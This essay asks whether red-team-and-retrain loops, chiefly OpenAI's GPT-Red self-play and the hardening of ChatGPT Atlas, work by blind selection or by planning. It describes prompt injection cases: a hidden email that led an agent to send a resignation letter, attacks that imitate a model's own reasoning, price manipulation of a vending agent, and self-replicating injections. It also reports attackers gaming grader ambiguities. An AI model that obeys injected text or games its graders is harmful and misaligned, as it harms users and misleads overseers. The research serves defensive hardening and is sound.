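# Natural selection or planning: how to judge a loop that repeatedly attacks and retrains an AI model

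## Two ways to optimize, and a loop that attacks and retrains a model

AI developers use a red-team-and-retrain loop to make a model harder to manipulate. One system, the attacker, searches for inputs that make the model, called the defender, misbehave. The developer trains the defender on the inputs that worked, and the attacker then starts again on the retrained version. One full cycle of attack, scoring and retraining is called a round. The procedure is one kind of update loop, which repeatedly tests a system and changes it according to the result.

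OpenAI described one such loop in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). The defender was the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser in which a language model can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf. The threat was prompt injection, which means hiding instructions for the model in a web page, document or email that it will read. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*, the attacker in one internal demonstration put an email with hidden instructions in a user's inbox. The agent came across the email while going through the inbox to draft an out-of-office reply. It followed the instructions and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead.

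OpenAI then trained the agent against attacks of this kind, and Tech Digest reports that, according to the company, the updated safeguards detected and blocked the email. A spokesperson declined to say whether the new measures had measurably reduced successful attacks, so the demonstration shows that one failure was fixed but little about how often the agent fails. The attacker is trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score, called the reward. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that it keeps training updated agents against its best attacker and gives priority to the attacks that still work.

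*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar loop, Self-RedTeam, in which a single language model writes an attack and then defends against it while a verifier scores both sides. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes another, in which OpenAI later trained an attacker of the same name and a varied group of defenders against one another.

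Natural selection and human design can both produce good camouflage. Natural selection gave some moths wings that match tree bark without any representation of a well-hidden moth. A designer of camouflage netting imagines the result and rejects bad patterns before anyone weaves them. The quality of the product does not reveal which kind of process made it. Saying that a loop "looks for" weaknesses or "tries" to make the model robust can therefore suggest planning that may not be there. The difference matters for safety because a process that predicts results could prepare for tests that have not happened yet.

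### Optimization as hitting a small target

Natural selection and deliberate design are both optimization processes. An optimization process reliably brings about outcomes that rank high on some measure and are rare among the possible outcomes. The writer and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky put a number on this idea: Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, asked how small a target the process hits within the space of everything that could have happened. The calculation needs a ranking of outcomes from worse to better and a way of counting them. One counts the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved, divides by the total, and takes the base-two logarithm of the reciprocal:

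optimization power in bits = log₂ (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

Each extra bit of optimization power halves the share of possible results that are at least as good as the one achieved. *How to measure optimisation power* discusses an example where a result that only one random try in a million would match comes to 19.9 bits.

That essay goes on to object that "a million random tries" is not well defined, because the number depends on what counts as random. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes this assumption explicit by including a default distribution, which states how likely each outcome would be if nobody acted or if some standard action took place. Yudkowsky had also raised a problem with the ranking. If thirty coin flips produce a random-looking sequence, we can't rule out a mind that wanted exactly that sequence. His answer is to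 assume an optimizer only where this improves predictions enough to justify the assumption, and only where no simpler description will do. For example, we don't need to assume a wish for heads to explain a coin that always comes up heads. He also accepted that nobody can calculate the figure exactly for most real problems.

With those limits, the measure fits a red-team-and-retrain loop reasonably well. The ranking depends on how often the defender resists attacks while still finishing its task, and the default is the same model without the adversarial training. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that one class of prompt injection succeeded over 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and succeeds less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Other things changed between those two models, so the loop may not account for the whole drop. Even so, networks that resist such attacks and stay useful must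 be very rare among all possible parameter settings, and the loop has helped find several in succession.

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay complained that the formula leaves out the number of trials. This is the important gap when comparing evolution with planning, because the formula measures only the result, not how the process reached it.

### Blind selection

Blind selection is optimization in which variants are tried in the world and the more successful are kept, with nothing in the process representing a goal or predicting results. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970 three conditions under which natural selection occurs, and none of them mentions genes or even life:

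- Variation: the members of a population differ from one another.
- Differential fitness: the differences affect how many descendants or copies each member leaves.
- Heredity: the copies resemble what they came from.

Successful traits spread through a pool of attack emails when three conditions hold. The emails must differ, or there is nothing to choose between. The best ones must be copied more often, or the mixture changes only by chance. The copies must also resemble the originals, or each round loses what the last one found. A trait is any measurable property that can become more or less common, such as whether an email poses as a system notice. Its fitness is how strongly it carries over into the next round.

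A single rule gives the size of the change:

new share = old share × success ÷ average success

Suppose that 10% of the attack emails imitate a system notice and succeed 60% of the time, while the rest succeed 20% of the time, and that each email is copied into the next round in proportion to its success rate. The average success rate is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.24, so imitation notices make up 0.1 × 0.6 ÷ 0.24, or 25%, of the next round. The average is then 0.30, and repeating the calculation gives shares of 50%, 75% and 90% in the following rounds. Imitation notices therefore grow from 10% to 90% of the pool in four rounds, without anyone needing to know why they work.

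Because the rule counts only this round's success, blind selection shrinks the share of a trait that lowers success now, even if the trait would greatly raise it ten rounds later. A variant with a share of zero stays at zero however successful it would have been, so copying errors, mixing or an outside source must supply new variants before selection can act on them. Success can also change between rounds. Once the developer has retrained the defender against fake system notices, for example, their success may drop below the average, and the same rule then shrinks their share.

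### Planning

A planner is a system that represents a goal, uses a model to predict the consequences of its options, and chooses based on those predictions. Familiar machines that lack one of these parts help show what the definition excludes.

The first part is a represented goal, which is something inside the system that specifies the outcome to aim for. Changing it would redirect the system's behaviour. A household thermostat's represented goal is its set temperature. The thermostat reads the current temperature and switches the heating on or off, but it has no world model, which is an internal representation used to predict the effects of actions. A weather forecasting program has an elaborate model of the atmosphere but no outcome that it steers towards.

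Third, a planner compares its options by their predicted results and discards the poor ones without trying them. A chess program does all three. It scores winning positions highly, the rules of chess give it an exact model of what each move leads to, and it rejects thousands of moves for every one it plays.

Prediction of this kind reduces the number of trials needed. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes how researchers had built learning systems with abstract models of their surroundings, which the systems used for a sort of "imagination" that let them learn with less trial and error.

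### One lock, opened both ways

A lock with five pins needs a key cut to the right depth for each pin. With ten possible depths per pin, there are 100,000 possible keys, and only one opens the lock. Opening it therefore amounts to 16.6 bits of optimization by Yudkowsky's measure, whatever the method.

Suppose first that the lock is worn and that a key turns slightly further for each cut that is right. A machine starts from a key on which every cut is wrong. It makes a copy with one cut altered at random, tries the copy in the lock, and keeps whichever of the two keys turned further. Then it repeats the procedure. On average the machine opens the lock after about a hundred tries. It has no record of where the pins sit and makes no prediction about any key. (Whoever built the machine did want the lock open, which brings the case closer to breeding, where a chooser with a purpose decides which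 variants survive.)

A locksmith with a drawing of the lock can make a working key in one try. The drawing shows the length of each pin, which the locksmith uses to work out which cuts would bring all five pins into line. The locksmith considers wrong keys along the way but rejects them on paper.

The two methods fail in different circumstances. If the drawing is of another lock, the locksmith's key will not turn, but the machine is unaffected because it doesn't use a drawing. If the lock is in good repair, a partly right key does not move at all, so the machine has no partial progress to keep and can only try keys at random. Even a search that never repeated a key would need about 50,000 tries on average, while the locksmith would still need one. This is a small example of how foresight can reach designs that blind selection cannot.

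Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, illustrated the point about partial success with a parable. Two watchmakers build watches of about 1,000 parts each, and the telephone keeps interrupting them. Tempus's unfinished watches fall to pieces whenever he puts them down. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts and joins ten of those into a larger unit, so he loses only a little work at each call. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Tempus needs about four thousand times as long per watch as Hora. Simon cautioned against taking the figure seriously as an estimate for biology. He concluded that the time a complex form needs to evolve depends critically on the number and distribution of stable intermediate forms. Of the two locks, only the worn one has such forms.

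### Selection and control, the world and the map

The AI researcher Abram Demski drew a related distinction in *Selection vs Control* (2019), though his terms are easy to confuse with the biological ones. He argued that "optimization" covers two clusters of processes. A selection process can produce any candidate from a space of possibilities, gets feedback on how good it is, and tries again; only the final output counts. Demski's standard example is an algorithm that tries one setting of a neural network's weights after another. A control process gets a single run. A heat-seeking missile, for example, cannot fly a thousand paths and keep the best one. Every correction it makes counts and affects which corrections it can make later.

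This changes what Yudkowsky's measure means. In selection, the space of possibilities is given, so one can compare the result with a random member of it. In control, only one path happens, so the "small target" is small relative to the paths the missile might have taken, and somebody has to decide which of those to count.

Demski classes natural selection as selection, along with the search inside a chess program, because the program considers many moves and evaluates each one. The game as a whole is control, since every move on the board counts, and he observes that the best known way to build a powerful controller is to put a search inside it. By the definitions above, however, the chess program is a planner because it tries candidate moves in a model of the board, unlike natural selection, whose candidates actually live or die.

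John Wentworth, another researcher in the same field, distinguishes the two by where the trials happen. In *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*, Wentworth (2021) imagines someone searching a pile of rocks for the heaviest one that does not exceed a reference weight. They could compare the rocks directly on a balance, discarding any that are too heavy and keeping the best so far. Or they could weigh every rock, enter the weights in a spreadsheet, run the same comparisons on those numbers, and then fetch the winning rock from the pile. Both methods use the same algorithm, but the first runs it on the world and the second on a map of the world.

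| Process | In Demski's terms | Where the candidates are tried | On the definitions above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Selection | In the world | Blind selection |
| Machine copying keys for the worn lock | Selection | In the world | Blind selection |
| Chess program choosing a move | Control, with selection inside | In a model of the board | Planner |
| Thermostat | Control | It compares no candidates | Neither |

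Wentworth also explains what a planner gains and loses by searching in a map instead of the world. Searching in the world assumes only that the balance works. Searching in a map is more prone to error because the scale may drift, a figure may be mistyped, or someone may fetch the wrong rock. But a planner can make the map before knowing what it is for and reuse it for other tasks. The same spreadsheet can find the lightest rock or a set of rocks with a given total weight, whereas the worn-lock machine has to start over when given a new lock.

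Readers of Wentworth's essay objected that a map is itself a physical thing in the world, so the two kinds of search may differ only in where the information sits, and that many cases are mixtures. For example, a missile may steer by satellite coordinates until it is near the target, then by its own sensors. The objection seems right as metaphysics, but the distinction is still useful in practice because others can observe the effects of a candidate that fails in the world. By contrast, an opponent who watches only the board cannot tell which moves a chess program evaluated and rejected.

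A trial in a red-team-and-retrain loop takes place in the world, in the relevant sense, even if the inbox is staged and the chief executive is fictional, because the actual defender reads the email and the developer records what the defender does. If the attacker instead used its own knowledge of the defender to predict how the defender would respond, and dropped weak drafts without sending them, that part of the loop would be planning.

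The two kinds of optimization can also contain each other. Blind selection produced animals that plan. In the other direction, Demski points to search algorithms that model which candidates are likely to score well, and notes that when each trial takes a lot of resources, it can be worth planning the next one to learn as much as possible. We therefore can't infer which kind of optimization a whole loop performs from what its parts do, or vice versa.

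### Where the question comes from

The idea that a retraining loop might itself be an agent arises from a dispute about whether advanced AI needs agents. *Reframing Superintelligence*, which Drexler wrote at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed that very capable AI could take the form of many separate services. He was arguing against a picture then common in AI safety, in which a single self-improving system comes to pursue its own goals across the whole world. His standing example is a translation system, which takes in a text and returns a text, and then the task is over. Knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology would improve its translations without giving it any reason to do anything besides translate.

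Drexler extended the argument to building AI systems. He treated developing new services as another service, writing that "Optimizing an AI system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task." Improvement could then continue indefinitely with no agent in charge. He insisted that the machinery that runs reinforcement learning is distinct from the agent it trains, and that rewarding one does not reward the other. He granted that training algorithms compete in something like an evolutionary process, but said they compete for the approval of developers, who keep some and discard others. He also counted red-team testing among the advantages of his scheme, since separate systems can check one another.

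Translation is a convenient example because nobody is changing the text to defeat the model. A browser agent faces attackers who study its defences and change their methods. OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams and social engineering and considers it unlikely ever to be fully solved. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) reports the company's view that some of these attacks will persist. Such a service needs continual retraining. Each round has a budget and an end, but the series of rounds has no planned end.

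This matters because Drexler's reassurance depends on tasks being bounded. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. Drexler replied that this holds only for goals of indefinite scope and duration, and that practical tasks are rarely of that kind. Keeping a model secure against adversaries seems to be indefinite, at least in duration, but a process can go on forever, as a river does, without having a goal that concerns the future. The task would be an exception to Drexler's point only if something in the loop represented later rounds and chose its present actions for their sake.

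Drexler gives reasons to doubt that a loop must contain any such thing. Systems can show what he calls tropisms, steady tendencies that come from local incentives. Useful software, for example, tends to survive without planning to, because people keep it. He writes that seeing a will in such tendencies would be much like attributing one to an ecosystem or an economy. He also acknowledges that evolutionary pressure has produced powerful agents from lesser systems before, that problematic agent-like behaviour could emerge in AI systems without anyone intending it, and that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents. Whether a given loop has only a tropism or something closer to a plan depends on where its new variants come from, what it tests them on, and what it carries forward from one round to the next.

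## Describing the loop: what is proposed, what is tested and what is kept

Whether a loop resembles blind selection or planning depends on details that the phrase "attack and retrain" leaves out. Six questions bring them out:

- What varies from one try to the next?
- Who or what proposes the new variants?
- What scores them?
- What carries over to the next try or round?
- What does the process discard?
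- Who can change the scoring or stop the process?

The machine that opens the worn lock makes each new key by altering the cuts at random. It scores each key by how far the key turns, then keeps the better of two keys and discards the other. Its builder can switch it off or change which kinds of key it keeps. This description includes no goal inside the machine and no prediction.

A red-team-and-retrain loop is harder to describe because it usually contains smaller loops, which differ in what is proposed, tested and kept. OpenAI's GPT-Red, announced in July 2026, is a good case because OpenAI published the training procedure along with the results.

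### From test questions to self-play

At first, automated red-teaming did not retrain the defender. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez and colleagues, 2022) used one language model to write test questions for another and a classifier to pick out the offensive answers. MART, a method from 2023, made this a loop by retraining both attacker and defender over several rounds. *SEAS* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2024) did the same for three rounds, after which its defender was about as secure as GPT-4.

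OpenAI observed that automated attackers tended either to repeat known attacks or to produce new ones that failed. Its paper *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) separated the choice of goal from the search for an attack. GPT-4 Turbo generated the goals, and a smaller model, about the size of GPT-3.5, learned to achieve them by attacking GPT-4 Turbo. The work included indirect prompt injection, the kind of attack that produced the resignation letter in OpenAI's Atlas demonstration. In direct prompt injection, the attacker instead writes to the model as its user and tries to override the developer's instructions.

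GPT-Red keeps this division of labour. It receives its goal from outside and has to find a way to reach it.

### One round of GPT-Red's training

GPT-Red learns by self-play, which here means that the attacker and a group of defenders train against one another. Wallace and colleagues describe each round as follows:

1. The training program draws an environment, consisting of a conversation, a set of files and one of the defenders.
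2. It picks a place where an attack could enter, usually the result of a tool that the defender uses, such as a web search. It also gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender leak a secret key.
3. The attacker drafts attacks, tries them on the defender and submits one when it is satisfied or runs out of time. The program discards the trial queries.
4. Automatic checks test whether the submitted attack is legitimate. If it isn't, the attacker's reward is zero.
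5. The program inserts the attack at the chosen place and lets the defender continue from there.
6. It scores both sides. The attacker earns reward for achieving its goal, and the defender for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models according to what they did and the reward they received.

The rules limit the attacker to roughly what an outsider could do. It may change a single tool result or a few unprivileged files, but not the user's own instruction files. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original text at the point of attack. After a trial query, it sometimes sees everything the defender did, and often the probabilities the defender assigned to each piece of its output. An outsider attacking a commercial product would rarely see those probabilities.

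The defender is rewarded for completing the user's task as well as for resisting attacks, because a model that refuses everything is secure but useless. OpenAI reports that the model it later trained on GPT-Red's attacks kept its ordinary capabilities and did not resist attacks merely by refusing more requests.

The seven steps contain two loops, and a third surrounds them. The **attempt loop** is the attacker's search in step 3. The **self-play loop** repeats all seven steps. The **release loop** repeats with each new public model, which OpenAI trains using its latest attacker. The attempt loop retrains nothing, so only the self-play and release loops have rounds in the full sense.

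### The attempt loop

The attacker's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, stay fixed during an attempt, while the draft attack changes. The attacker writes drafts in files, submits them to the defender through a tool, and reads the results, which can include comments from other language models acting as judges. It can also write programs that generate and test many drafts at once.

In one attempt that Wallace and colleagues reproduce, the defender's instructions were to pick out the first car brand in a message. The attacker wrote a program that tried several wordings of the same trick five times each. Four wordings misled the defender every time, and another did so only once. The attacker submitted one of those four, and it worked. It kept and discarded wordings much as the worn-lock machine does, but its proposals were different because they came from a language model that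 had read the defender's instructions. Whether writing them involved prediction needs a separate test.

Some queries are useful even when they fail as attacks. In another attempt, GPT-Red found a secret four-digit number by repeatedly dividing the remaining possibilities into groups and checking which group contained it. A process that kept only the drafts closest to success would have no basis for keeping such queries.

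Wallace and colleagues measured how much feedback helps an attacker. They had a language model act as the attacker, without training it for that role, and gave it the same number of queries under two conditions. In one, each attempt was independent. In the other, the model made its queries in sequence and could revise its attack after each result.

Even if tries are independent and each has only a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Sequential queries do better only if later tries improve on earlier ones. The sequential attacker broke the defender on a larger share of the problems than independent tries did, and its advantage was clearest when it had many queries. Since the weights were frozen in both conditions, the improvement came from information the attacker gathered during the attempt.

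Training strengthened this ability. In a replica of a public competition in indirect prompt injection, GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 when both made the same number of queries, and it tended to make more queries. According to OpenAI, it found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try. The competition fixed the scenarios in advance, so it could not test this possibility.

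An attacker can also search in a copy of the target and act only once on the real target. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description and a simulation of Vendy, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red tried many messages in the simulation, then used what it had found against the real agent. It got Vendy to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. CyberScoop reports that the earlier attacker for ChatGPT Atlas could similarly send a draft to a simulator, which ran through how the agent would behave if it came across the malicious content. In the terms of Wentworth's essay, such a simulator is a map when the attacker is searching for an attack on the live agent, even though each trial in the simulator really runs.

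An attacker normally loses its drafts and notes when an attempt ends. In one test, OpenAI let attackers carry lessons between ten data-theft scenarios against a coding agent and choose which scenario to attack next. GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-Red on the easy scenarios and then stalled, while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. Each attacker made three runs and kept no lessons from one run to the next.

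### The self-play loop

In the self-play loop, the behaviours of the attacker and the defenders vary. The loop changes the models' weights so that behaviour that earned reward becomes more likely, and those weights carry over to the next round. It does not keep a pool of successful attacks and copy them, which is what happened in the earlier example of the emails that imitate system notices.

The defenders evidently do not train on the discarded trial queries. But the attacker's update covers what it did during the attempt, including those queries, so a habit of probing the defender thoroughly can become more common if it tends to lead to reward. GPT-Red's greater use of the query tool is consistent with that.

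During training, the attacker's success rate dropped whenever the defender learned to resist the current approach and recovered when the attacker found another. Crude attempts to override the developer's instructions appeared early, and more elaborate attacks appeared later. In one class of these later attacks, planted text imitates the defender's own reasoning, so the defender treats the attacker's instructions as its own conclusions.

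In an arms race of this kind, each side could lose old skills as it learns new ones, so that neither improves overall. To check, Wallace and colleagues tested saved versions of the attacker against earlier and later versions of the defender. Later attackers did better against nearly every version. Attackers trained against a fixed defender did well against that defender but worse against others.

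The researchers also compared three sources of attacks for training a smaller GPT-5-series defender: a fixed language model, the same kind of model with access to the query tool, and an attacker that trained alongside the defender (self-play). Self-play produced the fastest improvement and the best final result on held-out tests, whose results never go into training. This is better evidence for the value of self-play than a comparison of two public models, because the experiment varied the attacker and controlled the rest of the set-up.

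#### Why one defender was not enough

In early experiments with a single defender, the attackers often converged on a narrow class of strategies. Adding defenders with different strengths made the attacks more varied. A calculation with invented numbers shows a possible reason. Suppose there are nine defenders, and one all-purpose attack works on each of them half the time. An attack tailored to one defender's weakness works on that defender 80% of the time, but on each of the other eight only 10% of the time.

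With a single defender, the attacker does best by repeating the tailored attack, so it has nothing to find out. Against a varied group of nine, that attack succeeds (0.8 + 8 × 0.1) ÷ 9, or about 18%, of the time, so the all-purpose attack is better. The attacker can do better still by first working out which defender it faces, because it can then pick the matching attack and succeed 80% of the time.

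Wallace and colleagues looked for this pattern by training an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders. They then tried the attacks it had found for each defender on the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, which indicates that the attacker had adapted them to each opponent. Because the defenders were frozen, the experiment shows how a variety of defenders affects the attacker but not how the defenders would have responded.

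#### What the score counts

The attacker earns reward for what the grader records, which can differ from what the developer cares about. In one task, the defender was not allowed to use pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the grading code counted the Chinese characters as a violation. A developer would probably not consider that a security failure. Wallace and colleagues write that their attackers commonly exploit such ambiguities.

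The checks in step 4 are meant to block some of these shortcuts. OpenAI uses both ordinary code and language models to reject attacks that break the rules, for example by exceeding a length limit. GPT-Red also trains on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get harmful content that the model should refuse to provide. For jailbreaks, the score measures how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. An attacker could score well by supplying harmful material and asking the defender to translate it, so a filter rejects such requests. Another filter rejects conversations that no real user would plausibly have. Each rule changes which attacks can earn reward, and therefore what the attacker learns to do.

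### The release loop

GPT-Red trained against past models up to and including GPT-5.5. After that training had finished, OpenAI used GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6, alongside that model's many other tasks, so the model OpenAI releases is not simply the winner of the self-play. At this stage, GPT-Red no longer learned from GPT-5.6's improvements, although it could still query a defender when composing an attack.

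GPT-Red had weaker predecessors. Wallace and colleagues write that OpenAI has used these predecessors' attacks in training every production model since GPT-5.2, but OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red dates the practice from GPT-5.3. GPT-5.2 came out on December 11, 2025, according to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*.

A production model can also influence the next attacker, both as its starting point and as one of its opponents. OpenAI started GPT-Red from the weights of GPT-5.5, which, according to the paper, had trained on attacks from a predecessor of GPT-Red. It then trained GPT-Red with about as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement learning of a recent production model. OpenAI expects this to continue, with more robust models making stronger attackers possible and stronger attackers making later models more robust. It keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys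 so that nobody outside the company can use the skills GPT-Red has acquired.

#### How well GPT-5.6 resisted

OpenAI divided one set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded. It trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. It also withheld whole collections of tasks, along with every attack on agents that write software. The main results, from the paper and the announcement, are these:

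| Test | What was new to GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out attacks by GPT-Red | Stronger attacks, other collections of tasks, or the whole field of software agents | GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% in every category, and up to 89% |
| Replica of the injection competition | The scenarios; GPT-Red wrote fresh attacks | Fewer than 4% of attacks succeeded |
| Human attacks from the competition | The scenarios and the attacks | GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, after correction of one grading error |
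| Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | Little; an early version of GPT-Red discovered this class | Resistance was 95.9%, against 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | Varied | GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% |

The held-out attacks give the lowest scores partly because OpenAI chose many of them for their strength, so 50% is not an estimate of how often GPT-5.6 fails in ordinary use. Ambiguous tasks and grading errors also make a perfect score impossible on some tests. The competition replica tested the model without the additional safeguards it has in a product, so the results overstate how often attacks would succeed in practice.

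Other features of the tests favour GPT-5.6. The attacker in the replica was GPT-Red, whose attacks had been used to train GPT-5.6. The scenarios were new, but an attacker with a different training history might find weaknesses that GPT-Red tends to miss. The human attacks were fixed texts written for a 2025 competition, and nobody revised them after seeing how GPT-5.6 responded. Wallace and colleagues say that models trained on a limited set of attacks can overfit to them and remain vulnerable to adversaries who adapt. A fixed test likewise doesn't measure how well a model resists such adversaries.

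The largest rise, from 5.2% to 95.9%, is again between two models that also differ in other ways. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed its hardest test of direct prompt injection one-sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier. The earlier model had already trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors, so this comparison gives some evidence about the effect of a stronger attacker and later training, but little about what would happen without an automated attacker.

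Wallace and colleagues say robustness is still far from solved. GPT-Red has had less training on image-based attacks, attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and jailbreaks. Indirect injection also remains harder to stop than direct injection. According to OpenAI figures reported by Cross (2026) in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, a later model released that October resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. About 1 in 10,000 direct attacks therefore succeeded, compared with 287 in 10,000 indirect ones. The indirect failure rate matters for a browser agent because almost every page it opens contains text from strangers.

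### Who can change the score or stop the loop

None of the seven steps lets the attacker or a defender rewrite its own reward. OpenAI's staff choose the environments, the goals, the validity checks and the amount of training and decide whether a model is ready for release. The attacker controls only when to stop searching within an attempt, subject to a time limit.

*OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered a new kind of attack on June 27, 2026. An injection could make an agent copy the injection into its own output, such as an outgoing email, and another agent that read the email might then copy it again. Each of OpenAI's examples shows one agent reproducing an injection in a simulation. None shows an injection spreading from agent to agent or affecting anything outside the simulated tools.

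People set self-copying as a goal, and the attacker worked out how to make an agent do it. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it trained with GPT-Red's kind of injection goals plus the goal of making the model repeat the injection in a public output channel. An attacker trained in the style of GPT-Red found the email and file examples. OpenAI now includes self-reproduction among the attacker's goals when it trains future models, and it expects those models to resist such injections better because they will have encountered them. A description that listed only the seven steps would miss that people chose this goal, because the goals come from outside those steps.

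If such injections did spread among agents in the world, the answers to the six questions would change. Agents could alter the text, and the versions they copied most often would become more common. No developer would set the score, and nobody could stop the whole process.

### Loops that vary or keep something else

Other recent loops share the basic arrangement of attacker, defender and score, but differ in ways that affect what training can produce.

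In Self-RedTeam, a single language model plays both attacker and defender, so one set of weights carries over everything it learns in either role. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from its public models, so what GPT-Red learns can't reach them through shared weights, but its attacks still shape them.

DuoGuard (2025) changes less because, as Wallace and colleagues point out, its defender is a classifier and not a general language model. The loop can change how well the classifier recognises harmful text, but it does not change the behaviour of the model that the classifier protects.

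*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-Cooperative Games* (Paulus et al., 2025) introduced AdvGame, which trains an attacker and a defender as separate models, as GPT-Red's self-play does. AdvGame differs in its scoring, because a judge picks the better of two responses instead of grading each one separately. A response can therefore earn reward by beating a poor alternative, so its success depends on what else the model produced.

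For GPT-Red, the six questions have the following answers in each of the three loops.

| | Attempt loop | Self-play loop | Release loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One cycle** | One draft and the defender's response | All seven steps, ending in an update of both sides | Training and release of one production model |
| **What varies** | The text or image of the attack | The behaviour of the attacker and the defenders | The production model, and the attacker used to train it |
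| **Who or what proposes variants** | The attacker, sometimes through programs it writes | The attacker and defenders, in environments that the training program draws | GPT-Red or a predecessor proposes attacks; OpenAI's staff design the models and their training |
| **What scores them** | The defender's response and comments from judge models, as the attacker reads them | Automatic graders and validity checks | Rewards during training, then held-out tests and the staff's judgement |
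| **What carries over** | Drafts, results and notes, until the attempt ends | The updated weights of both sides | Attack-finding methods and environments; a production model can become the next attacker's starting point and opponent |
| **What the process discards** | Rejected drafts, and the trial queries once the attacker has submitted | Invalid attacks, which earn nothing, and behaviour that training makes rarer | Nothing by rule, but the strongest attacks stay out of training and serve as tests |
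| **Who can change the scoring or stop it** | The attacker can stop early; OpenAI sets the goal and the limits | OpenAI's staff | OpenAI's staff and management |

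## Testing each part of the loop for planning

GPT-Red and the worn-lock machine both try variants and keep what works, so this behavior is not enough to show planning. A planner can also act on news of a change before the change affects any result, and it can accept a poor result now because it predicts a better one later. Blind selection can do neither, because only past results alter what it does next.

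### Advance notice

Suppose 90% of an attacker's attempts are type A and 10% are type B. After the developer retrains the defender, A succeeds 5% of the time and B 20%. Under the share-update rule, the average success rate is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 6.5%, so A's share falls to 0.9 × 0.05 ÷ 0.065, or 69%. Over the next two rounds, it falls to 36% and then 12%. A planner with advance information about the change switches to B immediately.

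| Round after the change | Blind selection: share of A | Blind selection: success rate | Planner with notice: share of A | Planner with notice: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 6.5% | 0% | 20% |
| Second | 69% | 9.6% | 0% | 20% |
| Third | 36% | 14.6% | 0% | 20% |
| Fourth | 12% | 18.2% | 0% | 20% |

By the fourth round the two attackers succeed almost equally often, so a tester who looks only at the end result will struggle to tell them apart. The attempts that help distinguish them come after the notice and before the first result. The notice should describe the change ("this defender now ignores most attacks of type A") without recommending B, because otherwise a system that only follows advice would pass.

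A reflex can also pass if the warning is familiar. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) gives the example of a cow keeping its blood warm. One centre in the cow's brain produces more heat only after the blood cools. But when ice-cold air blows past the cow, nerves in the skin detect it and the blood gets warmer without cooling first. The cow reacts to the cold air before its blood temperature drops, and it doesn't need to predict the drop, because evolution could have supplied the link between cold skin and extra heat.

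Testing the system with an unfamiliar change avoids this problem. If cold air somehow meant that the cow was about to overheat, the reflex would still produce heat, whereas a planner that understood the new situation would not. But passing this test does not prove that the system compared several options. *Selection vs Control* describes a guided missile that tracks its target with a simple world model but steers by a formula. It would respond correctly to a predicted turn without considering other courses.

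Failing the test can also have more than one explanation. A planner may misunderstand or disbelieve the notice, or keep trying A for a while to check it. A part of the loop that has no way to receive a notice will fail whether or not it plans.

### A worse result now for a better one later

Suppose an attacker has ten queries and needs one success. If it sends an attack that works 10% of the time ten times, it has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Or it could use the first query to ask a question that cannot succeed as an attack but reveals how the defender treats text from strangers. If the answer lets it write attacks that work 30% of the time, the nine remaining queries give it a 1 − 0.7⁹ = 96% chance. A rule that keeps only what has scored best so far would drop the question because it scored zero.

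A loop can pass this delayed-gain test through chance or habit rather than planning. For example, simulated annealing, a standard search method, sometimes accepts a worse candidate at random, which helps it escape dead ends. Habits can form when training rewards whole attempts. If attempts that open with a question tend to succeed, training makes that opening more common, even though nothing predicts its benefit.

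The tester can check for both by removing the later gain. For example, the tester could state in the notice that a different defender will answer the remaining nine queries, which makes the first answer useless. A planner would then skip the question, while an attacker acting out of habit would keep asking it, at least until the results weaken the habit.

A planner with a short horizon fails the delayed-gain test. A chess program that looks one move ahead predicts the results of its moves and compares them, but it won't sacrifice a piece to win five moves later. The tester therefore has to specify how long the gain is delayed. In a red-team-and-retrain loop, the gain may come later in the same attempt or only in a later round, and a part of the loop may pass the test for one delay but fail it for the other.

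### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

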